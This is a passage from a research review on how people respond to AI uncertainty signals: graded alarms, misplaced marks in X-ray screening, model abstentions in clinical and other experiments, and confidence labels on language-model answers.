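Wiczorek and colleagues found that grading roughly halved the needless repairs, a statistically significant reduction, and made no significant difference to missed faults. In the three-colour version, students still trusted the red alarms but gave the yellow warnings almost no credence, although about six of the 34 were true. The threshold had been set low partly to catch those six faults, but students in effect raised it by discounting the yellow warnings.

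If people disregard the lowest grade anyway, a plain alarm with a stricter threshold might work as well. The same laboratory later compared the two, again without giving participants a way to check the alarms. Students with the stricter alarm responded to nearly all of its alarms and missed fewer faults than students with either low-threshold alarm, plain or two-colour, even though the stricter alarm signalled fewer of the faults. The two-colour alarm did not do significantly better than the plain low-threshold one.

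Graded alarms look more useful when people can check them. Wiczorek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey, in which students who could not check answered about 70% of plain alarms. With a graded system, they answered 99% of red alarms and 31% of warnings. Other students could open the raw data, and they checked 92% of plain alarms. With the graded system, they checked 92% of warnings but only 37% of red alarms, and acted at once on the other red alarms. Among students who could check, those with plain and graded alarms made about equally few mistakes, but those with graded alarms completed more orders.

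People can therefore keep trusting an alarm with a low threshold if its doubtful grade prompts them to make an easy check. Grading then helps mainly by saving time on the clear cases, and less by catching extra errors. However, the three-colour experiment found no gain on the ordering task, and Wickens and Colcombe's three-level cockpit alert gave pilots no general benefit. None of the plant experiments combined graded alarms with both a check and the extra task, which would be the closest match to the work of a reviewer with a long queue.

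Developers can also tell people how reliable an alarm is. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) compared how disclosing different types of likelihood information affected trust, compliance, reliance and performance. The choice of figure matters because, in the plant, a notice that the alarm caught 80% of faults would have been true in every group, and students could not have worked out the precision from it. The benefit of disclosure may be modest, since people in Schuler's experiments who received likelihood information adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than people who had to learn from experience.

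### A mark in the wrong place

The plant's red light applied to a whole container, and checking the container showed whether it was faulty. Many AI tools mark only a particular sentence or region, and a reviewer who checks that part may learn nothing about the rest. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, studied the equivalent problem in airport security. They tested 112 professional screeners and analysed the results of 99.

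The screeners looked for bombs, guns and knives in 534 realistic X-ray images of cabin bags, with up to 15 seconds for each. An explosives detector put a red frame around anything that might be a bomb. It marked 48 of the 64 bombs (a hit rate of 75%) and put 32 frames on bags without a bomb (a false alarm rate of 7%), so its precision was 0.60.

The groups differed only in where the 32 false frames appeared. One group saw all of them on harmless bags. Another saw all of them on bags that held a gun or a knife outside the frame, and the researchers call these frames miscues. A third group saw 16 of each kind.

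Screeners who saw miscues missed about 8 percentage points more of the knives. Guns are easier to spot, and the group with only miscues did not miss significantly more of them than the group with none. All three groups found 90% to 93% of the bombs. Trust ratings were also similar across the groups, at about 3 on a seven-point scale, so a survey of the screeners would not have revealed the problem.

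Screeners may have missed knives because the frame drew their attention away, or because they stopped searching once they had dealt with it. Neither explains why the group with mixed errors missed about as many knives as the group with only miscues, despite seeing half as many miscues. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners in the miscue group learned that a frame without a bomb always meant a weapon elsewhere in the bag. Real detectors produce both kinds of error, so an airport screener could not draw that conclusion.

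Real bags also contain far fewer weapons than the test images, almost a quarter of which held a prohibited item. Airports raise the rate to between 2% and 4% by inserting artificial images and running covert tests. The researchers expect miscues to do more harm when targets are rare, citing laboratory work on mammograms by Kunar and colleagues (2017). In studies of cancer detection, readers benefited more from computer marks on the tumour than from marks elsewhere.

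Something similar could happen when a model summarises a contract and gives the right termination date but the wrong notice period. If the model repeats the wrong notice period in every sample but varies the date, a consistency-based score will flag only the date. The reviewer looks up the date, finds it correct and approves the summary. A developer who counts flags by document will record a hit, because the summary contained an error and carried a flag. A developer who counts by sentence will record a false alarm for the date and a miss for the notice period.

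Huegli and colleagues recommend that screeners send every framed bag to a second search, even when they think the frame is wrong, and still inspect the image for weapons. Under a similar rule, reviewers of AI answers would check the whole answer whenever the model marks any part of it. The reviewer in the example would then find the wrong notice period, but would also take longer to clear every needless flag.

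## Experiments with AI that withholds its answer

If a model marks the wrong clause in a contract summary, the reviewer can still read the rest, but an abstention leaves nothing to read. Developers usually estimate the benefit of abstention by simulation. They collect decisions that people made without AI, add the model's answers to the same cases, and use the human decision wherever the model would have abstained. This method assumes that knowing a model has abstained doesn't change people's decisions.

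A lot depends on that assumption. In the running example, with a threshold of 1.5, the model abstains on 110 of 1,000 cases and gets 50 of the other 890 wrong. If a reviewer working alone gets 80% of the 110 cases right, a simulation will predict 72 errors in total, compared with 100 when the model answers everything. But if the abstention message lowers the reviewer's accuracy on those cases to 70%, there will be 83 errors, and if it lowers it to 55%, there will be about 100, the same as without abstention.

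### Clinicians and a model that "defers"

Jabbour and colleagues tested the assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each clinician read nine cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden and severe breathing problem. Its three common causes are pneumonia, which is treated with antibiotics; heart failure, treated with diuretics; and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, treated with steroids. A patient may have any combination of these causes or none, so each case required three separate decisions.

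Clinicians reviewed the first three cases without AI. For the other six, a model scored each possible cause from 0 (unlikely) to 100 (likely). 125 clinicians, chosen at random, saw every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some scores. Before continuing, they had to confirm that a deferral meant the model might or might not consider the condition present.

The researchers used the correct diagnoses, rather than a real doubt score, to choose which predictions to withhold, so that about 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong (a precision of 0.89). They withheld 28 of 135 predictions (a flag rate of 21%), and about 91% of the rest were right (an NPV of 0.91). The corresponding d′ is about 2.4, higher than the best *SpanUQ* result, so most real systems would abstain less accurately.

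The table shows the treatment decisions for which the model's prediction was usually wrong.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong predictions led clinicians to give more unneeded treatments and miss more needed ones. Withholding those predictions eliminated nearly all the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. For every 100 needed treatments, clinicians who saw the deferral message missed 11 more than clinicians working alone, a statistically significant difference. Their overall accuracy was also lower, 55% against 62%, but that difference was not significant, so a study that measured only accuracy could have failed to detect the increase in missed treatments.

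The cry-wolf effect cannot easily explain this result, because nearly nine in ten abstentions were justified. Tiredness is a possible explanation, since the cases without AI always came first. But when the AI's prediction was shown, the same clinicians decided correctly more often than without AI (83% against 76%) and missed slightly fewer needed treatments. The participants were treating patients on paper, and Jabbour and colleagues note that clinicians may behave differently under the pressure of real care, and that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in this condition.

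### Silence read as "no disease"

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the result may have occurred because the clinicians took a deferral as a sign that the model had found nothing, even though they had just confirmed that it didn't mean this. They also suggest that the scores still on the screen brought the other causes to mind more easily, so a patient with a high score for heart failure seemed less likely to have pneumonia as well.

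The clinicians' diagnoses support the idea that they treated the model's silence as evidence against disease. When the model deferred, they missed 46% of the conditions that were present, compared with 39% without AI, and wrongly diagnosed 21% of those that were absent, compared with 28%. Neither change was significant on its own, and overall accuracy was nearly the same (62% against 63%). In signal detection terms, d′ stayed at about 0.9 while the clinicians' cutoff *C* rose by 0.2, meaning they needed more evidence before diagnosing a disease. For treatment decisions, the cutoff rose by 0.13, but d′ also fell, from about 0.75 to 0.43. The d′ and *C* estimates are calculated from averages with wide margins of error.

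In many real systems, clinicians would be wrong to read an abstention as "no disease". Suppose 20% of patients have pneumonia and a well-calibrated model abstains whenever its estimated probability of pneumonia is between 30% and 70%. At least 30% of the patients on whom it abstains will have pneumonia, so an abstention should make the clinician more suspicious than usual.

Experience with similar tools may help clinicians avoid missing needed treatments when an AI defers to them. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice, the share of needed treatments missed rose from 30% without AI to 43% after a deferral. Among the 78 who had used one, it rose only from 35% to 37%. This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers did not test the difference for significance. The experienced clinicians were also older, more often men, and more often physicians rather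 than nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Profession alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because missed treatments rose by about the same amount among physicians (11 points) as among the others (10 points). The survey asked about any "clinical decision support tool", which includes much software without AI.

### When withholding an answer is still worthwhile

The rule for flags also applies to abstention. A model should withhold an answer when its chance of being wrong exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*), where *F* is now the loss from withholding a right answer and *M* is the loss from showing a wrong one. The clinicians' results roughly indicate how much the simulation's assumption affects this threshold.

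Under the assumption, withholding a wrong prediction would raise accuracy from 50% to 62%, so *M* is 12 points. Withholding a right one would lower accuracy from 81% to 76%, so *F* is 5 points. Clinicians scored 81% when they saw every prediction and 76% when they worked alone. The model should abstain when its chance of being wrong exceeds 5/17, or 29%.

Withholding the wrong predictions raised accuracy by only 5 points, to 55% instead of 62%. If the deferral message also lowered accuracy by 7 points on cases where the model was right, *F* would be 12, and the model should abstain only when its chance of being wrong exceeded 71%. The experiment withheld too few right predictions to measure that loss, and the drop from 62% to 55% was not significant. Still, a developer who relies on simulation could easily set the threshold too low.

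Another experiment suggests a much lower figure. In *Know What Not To Know*, Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) asked 108 people to label 30 short phrases from shoppers' descriptions as referring to a laptop or a jacket. Ten of the phrases were ambiguous, such as one asking for good quality from any brand. The group shown correct suggestions for these labelled 76% of them correctly, the group shown wrong suggestions 42%, and the group whose software abstained 69%. Withholding a right suggestion lost 7 percentage points and withholding a wrong one gained 27, so it would be best to abstain when the chance of error exceeds about 21%.

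The clinicians had X-rays, laboratory results and their training to rely on, while participants labelling an ambiguous phrase had little except the suggestion. Many did not notice its influence, and 56% of those who saw wrong suggestions said the suggestions had not affected them. Papenmeier and colleagues had no group that worked without the software, so they could not test whether abstention is neutral. They found that people rated the abstaining software as competent and trustworthy as the other versions, though it abstained on a third of the phrases.

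### Deferral with and without the prediction

The earliest of these experiments found that telling people that a model had deferred improved their decisions. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, 198 people judged whether each of 80 photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. A model had deferred on all 80, but the screen mentioned the deferral for only half of them and showed the model's prediction for half, in every combination. The table shows the share of correct judgements. The two figures on the right are approximate, calculated from published averages.

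| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | 56% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | 59% |

Telling participants that the AI had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 points when the prediction was hidden. The researchers think participants inferred the image was difficult and concentrated harder, but they didn't measure effort or time.

Showing participants the model's prediction lowered their accuracy because wrong predictions hurt more than right ones helped. Without a message about the deferral, a wrong prediction reduced accuracy by 8.7 points, and a right one increased it by 5.1. Participants tended to make mistakes on the same images as the model. When they didn't see the prediction, they got 66% right on images the model had classified correctly and about 50%, no better than guessing, on images it had misclassified. Right predictions therefore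 often confirmed what participants already thought, while wrong ones appeared on the images they were least sure about.

This is also a problem for abstention. Volunteers had been about 96% accurate on ordinary images from the same project, but the deferred images were the most difficult ones, about 1% of the total. A developer who used the 96% figure to predict human accuracy on deferred images would greatly overestimate it. On the images where the model's abstention prevented an error, the human reviewers did no better than chance.

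The deferral message may have had opposite effects because the two tasks were set up differently. The wildlife judges answered a single question and saw no other scores when the AI withheld its answer, while the clinicians saw a deferral next to scores for two other diseases. Accuracy figures for the wildlife images also wouldn't show whether judges had shifted from one kind of error to the other. The researchers doubted that their result would hold for other datasets, uses or levels of expertise.

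Some systems could withhold their verdict and still offer help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that a model had passed to people because its confidence was low. The model's first choice was wrong on 76. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on questions where its first choice was right. Where its first choice was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not significant. A shortlist of two therefore seems less misleading than a single wrong prediction, though it would be useless for yes-or-no questions.

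### Trust in the answers that remain

Abstaining may also affect how people treat the answers a model does give. To test this, Wolczynski and colleagues gave people eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card, and analysed the results of 455 participants. Each person chose an option, read the AI's message and could then change their choice. For one group, the AI withheld its advice on two decisions picked at random from the third to the sixth, and displayed "No advice available". The researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option in the last two decisions, where both groups received advice under the same rule.

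| | Constant advice | Advice with two abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Other participants (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant, but the fall among the non-experts was not significant on its own. Participants' self-rated expertise predicted their reaction to abstention, but how well they chose before seeing advice did not.

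The abstentions seem to have prevented a loss of interest in advice more than they increased it. Among self-rated experts whose first choice was poor, both groups accepted advice at similar rates before the first abstention or the equivalent point (61% and 57%). Afterwards, the rate was 67% in the group with abstentions and 41% in the group with constant advice.

Part of that gap may come from how the AI advised the comparison group. On the two decisions where the first group got no advice, the AI told the comparison group to choose a different good option, even if they had already chosen a good one. Withholding advice may therefore have looked better because the alternative was to contradict experts unhelpfully. The researchers found no sign that experts who faced more disagreement later accepted less advice, but with only 115 experts across both groups, they could easily have missed an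 effect.

Experts in the abstention group also reported less mental burden (2.14 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale), which fits the researchers' view that constant advice is tiring to evaluate. The other participants reported no difference. But the researchers estimated that lower burden accounted for only about 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference in acceptance, and they measured burden only after the decisions were over.

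The abstentions were also unusual in that none of them prevented an error. Each decision had two good options and the AI always recommended one of them, so the advice it withheld was always sound and the precision of the abstentions was zero. Participants couldn't discover this, because they received no feedback and the instructions had told them that the AI gave advice when its input was likely to help. The experiment therefore measures how people react to abstentions they have reason to think sensible. It used a single abstention rate and lasted about 15 minutes, so it can't show what would happen if abstentions became more frequent or if users learned that they were needless.

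The clinicians treated the visible predictions much the same with or without abstentions. They made 83% of the decisions with visible predictions correctly when the model deferred on others, and 81% when it showed every prediction. The results do not show whether clinicians who rated themselves as experts reacted differently.

Nahar and colleagues tested whether users draw the reasonable inference that a model which sometimes abstains is more careful about the answers it does give. Each participant saw 18 questions, and the system refused to answer none, two or four of them. Participants rated the system's answers as no more accurate or confident when it sometimes refused.

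That judgement was fair here, because the researchers assigned refusals without regard to difficulty, and half of the remaining answers were false no matter how often the system refused. If a real model abstained on its weakest answers, the rest would deserve more trust, but the experiment doesn't show whether people would notice.

Explanations helped less when refusals were more frequent. When the AI refused twice, giving a short reason, such as a lack of relevant information, raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When it refused four times, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. Participants gave ratings but did not use the answers to make decisions, so the study can't show whether frequent refusals would make them more careless or more careful.

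### Varying how often a model advises

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) comes closest to testing both frequency and precision. In the experiment, 1,096 people estimated the risk that criminal defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. Each participant judged 50 defendants, making a first estimate alone. One group then always saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own, while another group never saw it.

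Three more groups saw the algorithm's estimate only about a third of the time. In the first group, the researchers chose these occasions at random. In the second, a trained model was designed to show advice only when the algorithm was likely to be more accurate than the person. In the third, the researchers used the known outcomes to time the advice perfectly. Withholding advice was justified when the person's first estimate was at least as good as the algorithm's. The precision figures in the table are derived from the published rates. A score of 1 would mean perfect predictions.

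| When advice appeared | Share of silences that were justified | Advice that people followed exactly | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | – | 0.719 |
| Always | – | 31% | 0.770 |
| At random | 0.57 | 68% | 0.755 |
| When a trained model chose | 0.79 | 74% | 0.781 |
| With perfect timing | 1.00 | 72% | 0.825 |

Better timing made people's predictions more accurate but hardly changed how often they followed advice. The participants never learned what the defendants had done, so they had little chance to notice that the timing was good. How often they received advice seems to have mattered much more. People who got advice at random followed it more than twice as often as people who always got it, though the advice was no better. Within the random group, those who received less advice also followed it more often, with a modest correlation of −0.23.

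Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect and caution that other differences between the groups may have contributed to the large gap. If the effect is real, a model that abstained often, and on the wrong cases, might lead reviewers to rely more on its remaining answers without making those answers more reliable. Wolczynski and colleagues looked for a related effect and found no sign that abstention raised experts' confidence in the AI's recommendations.

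In this experiment, when the algorithm's estimate did not appear, the person's first estimate automatically became final. Unlike the clinicians, participants therefore never had to decide a case knowing that the algorithm had withheld its estimate, which is the decision that matters most after an abstention.

Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023), in *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, varied the confidence threshold for showing people the AI's recommendations. Their 78 professional annotators marked faces in videos for software to blur. One group worked without AI. A second saw only the boxes the AI had drawn with high confidence, and a third also saw doubtful ones. The third group worked faster and found more of the faces.

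The reason is that an annotator can delete a false box with two clicks but has to draw a missing one and adjust it over many frames. When an answer is much easier to reject than to produce, withholding doubtful answers can waste the reviewer's time even if many of them are wrong. Xu and colleagues also found that annotators who had worked with the stricter AI performed worse once everyone had to work without help. However, the stricter AI never indicated that it was withholding anything, so the result shows the effect of missing suggestions, not how people react to an abstention.

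No published experiment seems to vary the rate and the precision of explicit abstentions separately and measure what people then decide. There is therefore no direct evidence on whether needless abstentions lead reviewers to handle deferred cases carelessly, or how many it would take.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would need at least four groups of reviewers, one for each combination of low or high abstention rate and low or high precision. The share of visible answers that are right should be the same in every group, because otherwise reviewers might be reacting to the quality of the answers. Holding that share at 95% determines how often the underlying model must err in each group.

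| Abstention rate | Precision of abstentions | Model's overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 7.5% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 12.5% |
| 30% | 0.3 | 12.5% |
| 30% | 0.8 | 27.5% |

In experiments with warning lights, changing the base rate also changes what participants see. It doesn't have to in this experiment, because all the additional errors are among the withheld answers. The four groups would see equally good answers and differ only in how often the model abstained and whether the abstentions were justified.

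One more group would work without AI, and another would work with a model that always answers. Cases would rotate among the groups so that researchers could compare decisions on the same case after an abstention, with an answer visible and with no AI. Precise abstentions would fall on harder cases, so without this rotation people would seem to handle abstentions badly when the difficulty of the cases explained their errors.

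Participants also need a way to learn how good the abstentions are. After each decision, the screen could show half of each group what the model would have answered. The other half would get no feedback, like many reviewers at work. If the precision of the abstentions affected only the people with feedback, reviewers without it could fail to notice a poorly chosen threshold for a long time.

The experiment would mainly measure reviewers' false positives and false negatives on withheld cases, how often they accept right and wrong visible answers, and how long they spend on each case. If there is a cry-wolf effect, reviewers should spend less time and make more errors on withheld cases when abstentions are imprecise. If there is a scarcity effect, they should accept more visible answers, including wrong ones, when abstentions are frequent. The experiment could also vary the abstention message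 to test whether saying that the disease may well be present stops reviewers from interpreting a withheld answer as "no disease".

The experiment would not need many participants. Each group would need about 360 independent decisions on withheld cases to give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 31% to 41%. If each person made ten such decisions and their decisions were mildly correlated, about 70 people per group would be enough, or roughly 420 in all. Adding feedback as a separate comparison would double the number of participants needed in the four abstention groups.

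The time participants would need is a bigger obstacle. At an abstention rate of 10%, a participant must review 100 cases to see ten abstentions, and the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study took about 20 minutes to review nine cases. An organisation that already uses an abstaining model could run the test during ordinary work by assigning reviewers to different thresholds for a month. It would also have to withhold some confident answers at random, because changing only the threshold changes both the abstention rate and the precision.

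## Experiments with AI that answers and flags its doubt

When a model flags doubtful answers instead of withholding them, researchers can learn whether people ignore the flags by recording how often people check the flagged answers. To learn whether flags make people careless with the other answers, researchers also need a comparison group that sees the same answers without flags. People who check few unflagged answers might have checked just as few if the model had flagged nothing. Many experiments on language models neither record checking nor include such a group, and instead measure agreement with the AI or ratings of trust.

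### Hedged answers and plain ones

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) showed that a few words of doubt can change how people respond to an AI's answers. Their 404 participants answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people had less confidence in it, agreed with it less often and answered more accurately themselves. Impersonal hedges had a weaker effect. Later experiments have found that other kinds of flag can raise agreement, and that a flag's effect depends heavily on whether it is right.

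In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people 106 questions about the capitals of little-known countries. Participants saw only the opening words of an AI's reply and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. When the opening expressed doubt, about 90% chose to look the answer up. Nearly 90% relied on the AI when the opening expressed certainty, and nearly 90% also did so when it was a plain phrase such as "The answer is", so people treated the absence of a hedge much like a statement of certainty.

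Participants in this experiment only had to say they would look an answer up, which took no effort, so the 90% rate for hedged answers is probably higher than it would be among busy reviewers. The result for plain answers is harder to interpret because every participant saw a mix of hedged and plain openings. People might accept plain answers just as readily from a model that never hedges.

### Marked words and diagrams of an argument

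*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* includes the missing comparison. 192 people who did not work in medicine answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Each question came with an answer that GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, had written in advance, and half of these answers were wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or use a Google search panel, and the researchers logged both.

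There were four groups of 48. One saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw individual words shaded red, with darker shading for words the model had given a lower probability. The fourth saw a diagram of the model's main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with an uncertainty score based on the model's own estimate.

Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, an odds ratio of 1.62 after allowing for differences between people and between questions. Agreement rose by about six percentage points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so participants' accuracy stayed at about 65%. They didn't click links or search significantly more or less than the group without marks.

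The marks of doubt made people agree more, which seems odd. The researchers suggest that seeing a few shaded words may reassure readers about the rest. Participants could also adjust the threshold for shading, which let them choose how much doubt they saw. Highlighting of any kind may also make an answer look more carefully prepared. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students each checked ten AI answers and were more likely to accept an answer when its supporting facts were highlighted, though those highlights marked evidence rather than doubt.

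The diagram did not change agreement, but people who saw it checked less. They clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without marks, and ran a web search on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They also reported basing their answer on the AI more often (74.3% compared with 67.5%).

The researchers suggest that readers relied on the diagram instead of checking an outside source. Readers normally open a source because the answer alone gives them little basis for judging it. A diagram with objections and percentages looks like an assessment someone has already made, so readers can weigh the percentages and feel they have checked the answer. But the percentages come from the model that wrote the answer, so they may not reflect errors the model made confidently.

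Some of the searches people skipped may have been unnecessary. With the diagram, people searched on 15.7% of questions when the AI was right and 33.9% when it was wrong. The rate for wrong answers is close to the overall rate without marks, so the diagram may mainly have reduced searches on questions the AI got right. But people's accuracy did not improve, and they were less confident in their own answers. The questions were also so hard that searching did not always help. One participant who reported checking carefully still got only half of them right. The experiment therefore can't show how many errors people would miss in work where checking usually reveals the right answer.

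The harm from reassurance depends on whether people still check the flagged answers. In the running example, with the threshold at 1.5, the model flags 110 of 1,000 answers, including 50 of the 100 errors. A reviewer who checks 56% of answers at random, without flags, will make 560 checks and find 56 errors. If the same reviewer checks only the flagged answers, they will find 50 errors, six fewer, with 450 fewer checks. But a reviewer who treats the flags as a substitute for checking, and looks up only 32% of answers at random, will find 32 errors.

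The logs covered whole questions, so they don't show whether people looked up the shaded words or the unshaded ones. That matters when a mark is in the wrong place, as with the misplaced frames on airport X-rays. *SpanUQ* advises designers to avoid any visual convention that implies someone has verified the unmarked text, and to explain that low uncertainty doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

### What people take confidence to mean

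A confidence label can also reassure people who misunderstand it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29. One took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified", and said she would then not need to check the answer herself. Others thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

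Someone who reads "85% confident" as a probability expects about one such answer in seven to be wrong, while someone who thinks it means the answer has already been checked has no reason to check it themselves. Only one interviewee clearly expressed the second view, so the interviews can't show how common it is. The researchers also surveyed 1,000 American AI users, and about 95% said they verified some answers but not all. They mostly looked online or read the AI's sources. Asking the AI how confident it was ranked among the least common methods.

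In the team's experiment, 5,151 people each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a gardening, mathematics or medical question. Some screenshots had a confidence label, a percentage or a list of sources, and others had no indicator. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right. People rated high-confidence answers as slightly more accurate than low-confidence ones (3.77 against 3.62 on a five-point scale), a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. The label affected ratings of right and wrong answers about equally.

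The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right. After that, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to trust, while correctness made a very large one. But people no longer need a confidence label once they know the right answer. A misleading label does its harm before then, and many reviewers never learn the right answer. The experiment also measured only attitudes, so it doesn't show whether the labels would have changed how much people checked.

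*Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) has the same limit. Its participants rated a model as more trustworthy with any of six displays of factuality scores than with none. Trust rose among those who had first thought the answer inaccurate and fell among those who had thought it accurate. The scores may have corrected both groups, but some of the change would probably have happened anyway, because people who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time.

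### Right answers that people reject

A needless flag can lead people to reject a right answer. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with a suggestion from a simulated AI. Each suggestion had a high, medium or low confidence label, and half of the suggestions were right. The label was appropriate on eight puzzles, with high confidence in a right suggestion or low confidence in a wrong one, and reversed on seven. Seeing the suggestion raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with appropriate labels, but by only 2 on those with reversed labels.

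If a low-confidence label is a flag, a low label on a right suggestion is a false alarm and a high label on a wrong one is a miss. Fregosi and colleagues measured the effect of false alarms on people who first answered wrongly and then saw a right suggestion. Their index compares keeping the wrong answer with switching to the right one, with values above 1 meaning that keeping it was more common. The index was 5.96 when the label was low and 0.53 when it was high. Misses also did harm, because people gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion more readily when the label was high. But each puzzle always had the same label and the same place in the order, so differences between puzzles may explain part of the result. Everyone saw labels, so the experiment also can't show whether the labels helped overall.

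The participants could only accept or reject a suggestion, not check it. In the chemical plant experiments, a check button almost stopped people from ignoring imprecise alarms. Likewise, a reviewer who can open the source may spend ten minutes checking a correct answer that was flagged needlessly, but still keep it.

Other experiments have found a similar loss. Warren and colleagues cite one in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an AI's output reduced over-reliance but also made people more likely to reject correct responses. A useful flag should lower acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones, and ideally it would lead people to accept more of the right ones.

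An AI that gives reasons for doubt may do this. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge AI answers to science and mathematics problems that were mostly too hard for them. Half the answers were wrong. Some participants saw only the answer, some also saw an argument for it, and some saw arguments for and against it. The table compares these groups with those in the medical experiment. In the last three rows, the shares of wrong answers accepted are calculated from published accuracy figures.

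| Experiment and display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, no marks | 83% | 52% |
| Same experiment, score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% |
| Same experiment, shaded words | 89% | 57% |
| Same experiment, diagram | 82% | 52% |
| Palod and colleagues, answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Same experiment, argument for | 75% | 58% |
| Same experiment, arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

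Only the arguments for and against moved both figures in the right direction, but with 25 people in each group, chance could easily produce a difference that large. The single score for the whole answer moved both figures in the wrong direction, but not significantly. The shaded words and the one-sided argument made people more willing to accept any answer.

### Probabilities on two kinds of puzzle

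The same display can work differently on different tasks. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 100 students visual pattern puzzles and 80 students logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI's suggestion was right on 60% of the problems. Some students saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the probability the AI gave each answer, or an explanation.

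On the visual puzzles, students who saw probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, more than any other group, while those who saw explanations written by a language model corrected 16.2%. With only 20 students in each group, the differences in correction rates were not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.055).

The probabilities did not help on the LSAT questions. Students who saw them corrected more errors than students who saw only the suggestion (35.0% against 27.5%), but agreed with fewer right suggestions (55.0% against 62.5%). Right suggestions were more common than wrong ones, so their accuracy was slightly lower, at 47.0% against 48.5%. Explanations raised accuracy to 72.5%.

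Cohen and colleagues point out that the two AI systems expressed doubt differently. On the visual puzzles, the AI often spread its probabilities over several answers. On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave a wrong answer a very high probability, so the probabilities were little help to students in finding its errors. The tasks, models and explanations also differed, and the experiments can't separate the effects of these differences.

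People may not make full use of an AI's probabilities, even when the probabilities are useful. On the visual puzzles, the researchers tried a simple rule that took the AI's answer when its first choice was much more probable than its second, and otherwise kept the student's. The rule scored 69.5%, while the students who had seen the same probabilities scored 60.5%. The rule reused those students' answers, so a test with new participants might show a smaller gain.

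Confidence is most useful when the person and the model disagree, because someone then has to decide which to believe. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) recorded matches between teams of expert quiz players and AI agents. When the humans and the AI disagreed, the model's reported confidence was close to chance as a guide to which was right. A confidence score that looks good on average can therefore be weak in the cases where a reviewer needs it.

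### Learning to reinterpret confidence

People often take an AI's stated confidence at face value. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of participants with an overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. The rate of misuse, meaning reliance on the AI when it was wrong, was 41% in this group and 28% among participants whose AI was well calibrated.

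With immediate feedback, people can learn to correct for such a bias. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a brief animation of coloured dots, then an AI's judgement of which colour had more dots and its confidence in that judgement. Participants said whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. Both colours had the same number of dots, so the AI's stated confidence was the only clue. The AI was "right" half of the time.

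With an overconfident AI, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten of 50 trials to 87% in the last ten, and the share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 62% to 19%. People with a well-calibrated or underconfident AI improved about as much. A fourth group had an AI whose confidence was reversed, so that high confidence meant it was probably wrong. This group's accuracy reached only 69%, and 44% of its members never learned to interpret the AI's confidence correctly.

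The researchers explain the learning with a simple model. If *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is the chance of being right that the participant believes in, then

log(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c*/(1 − *c*)).

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly they respond to differences in its confidence. After each trial, both numbers shift in proportion to the gap between what the person expected and what happened. With the overconfident AI, the average *b* fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while the average *w* rose from about 0.55 to 2.8. By those averages, at the start people took a stated confidence of 60% to mean the AI had about a 70% chance of being right, and by the end they took it to mean about 32%.

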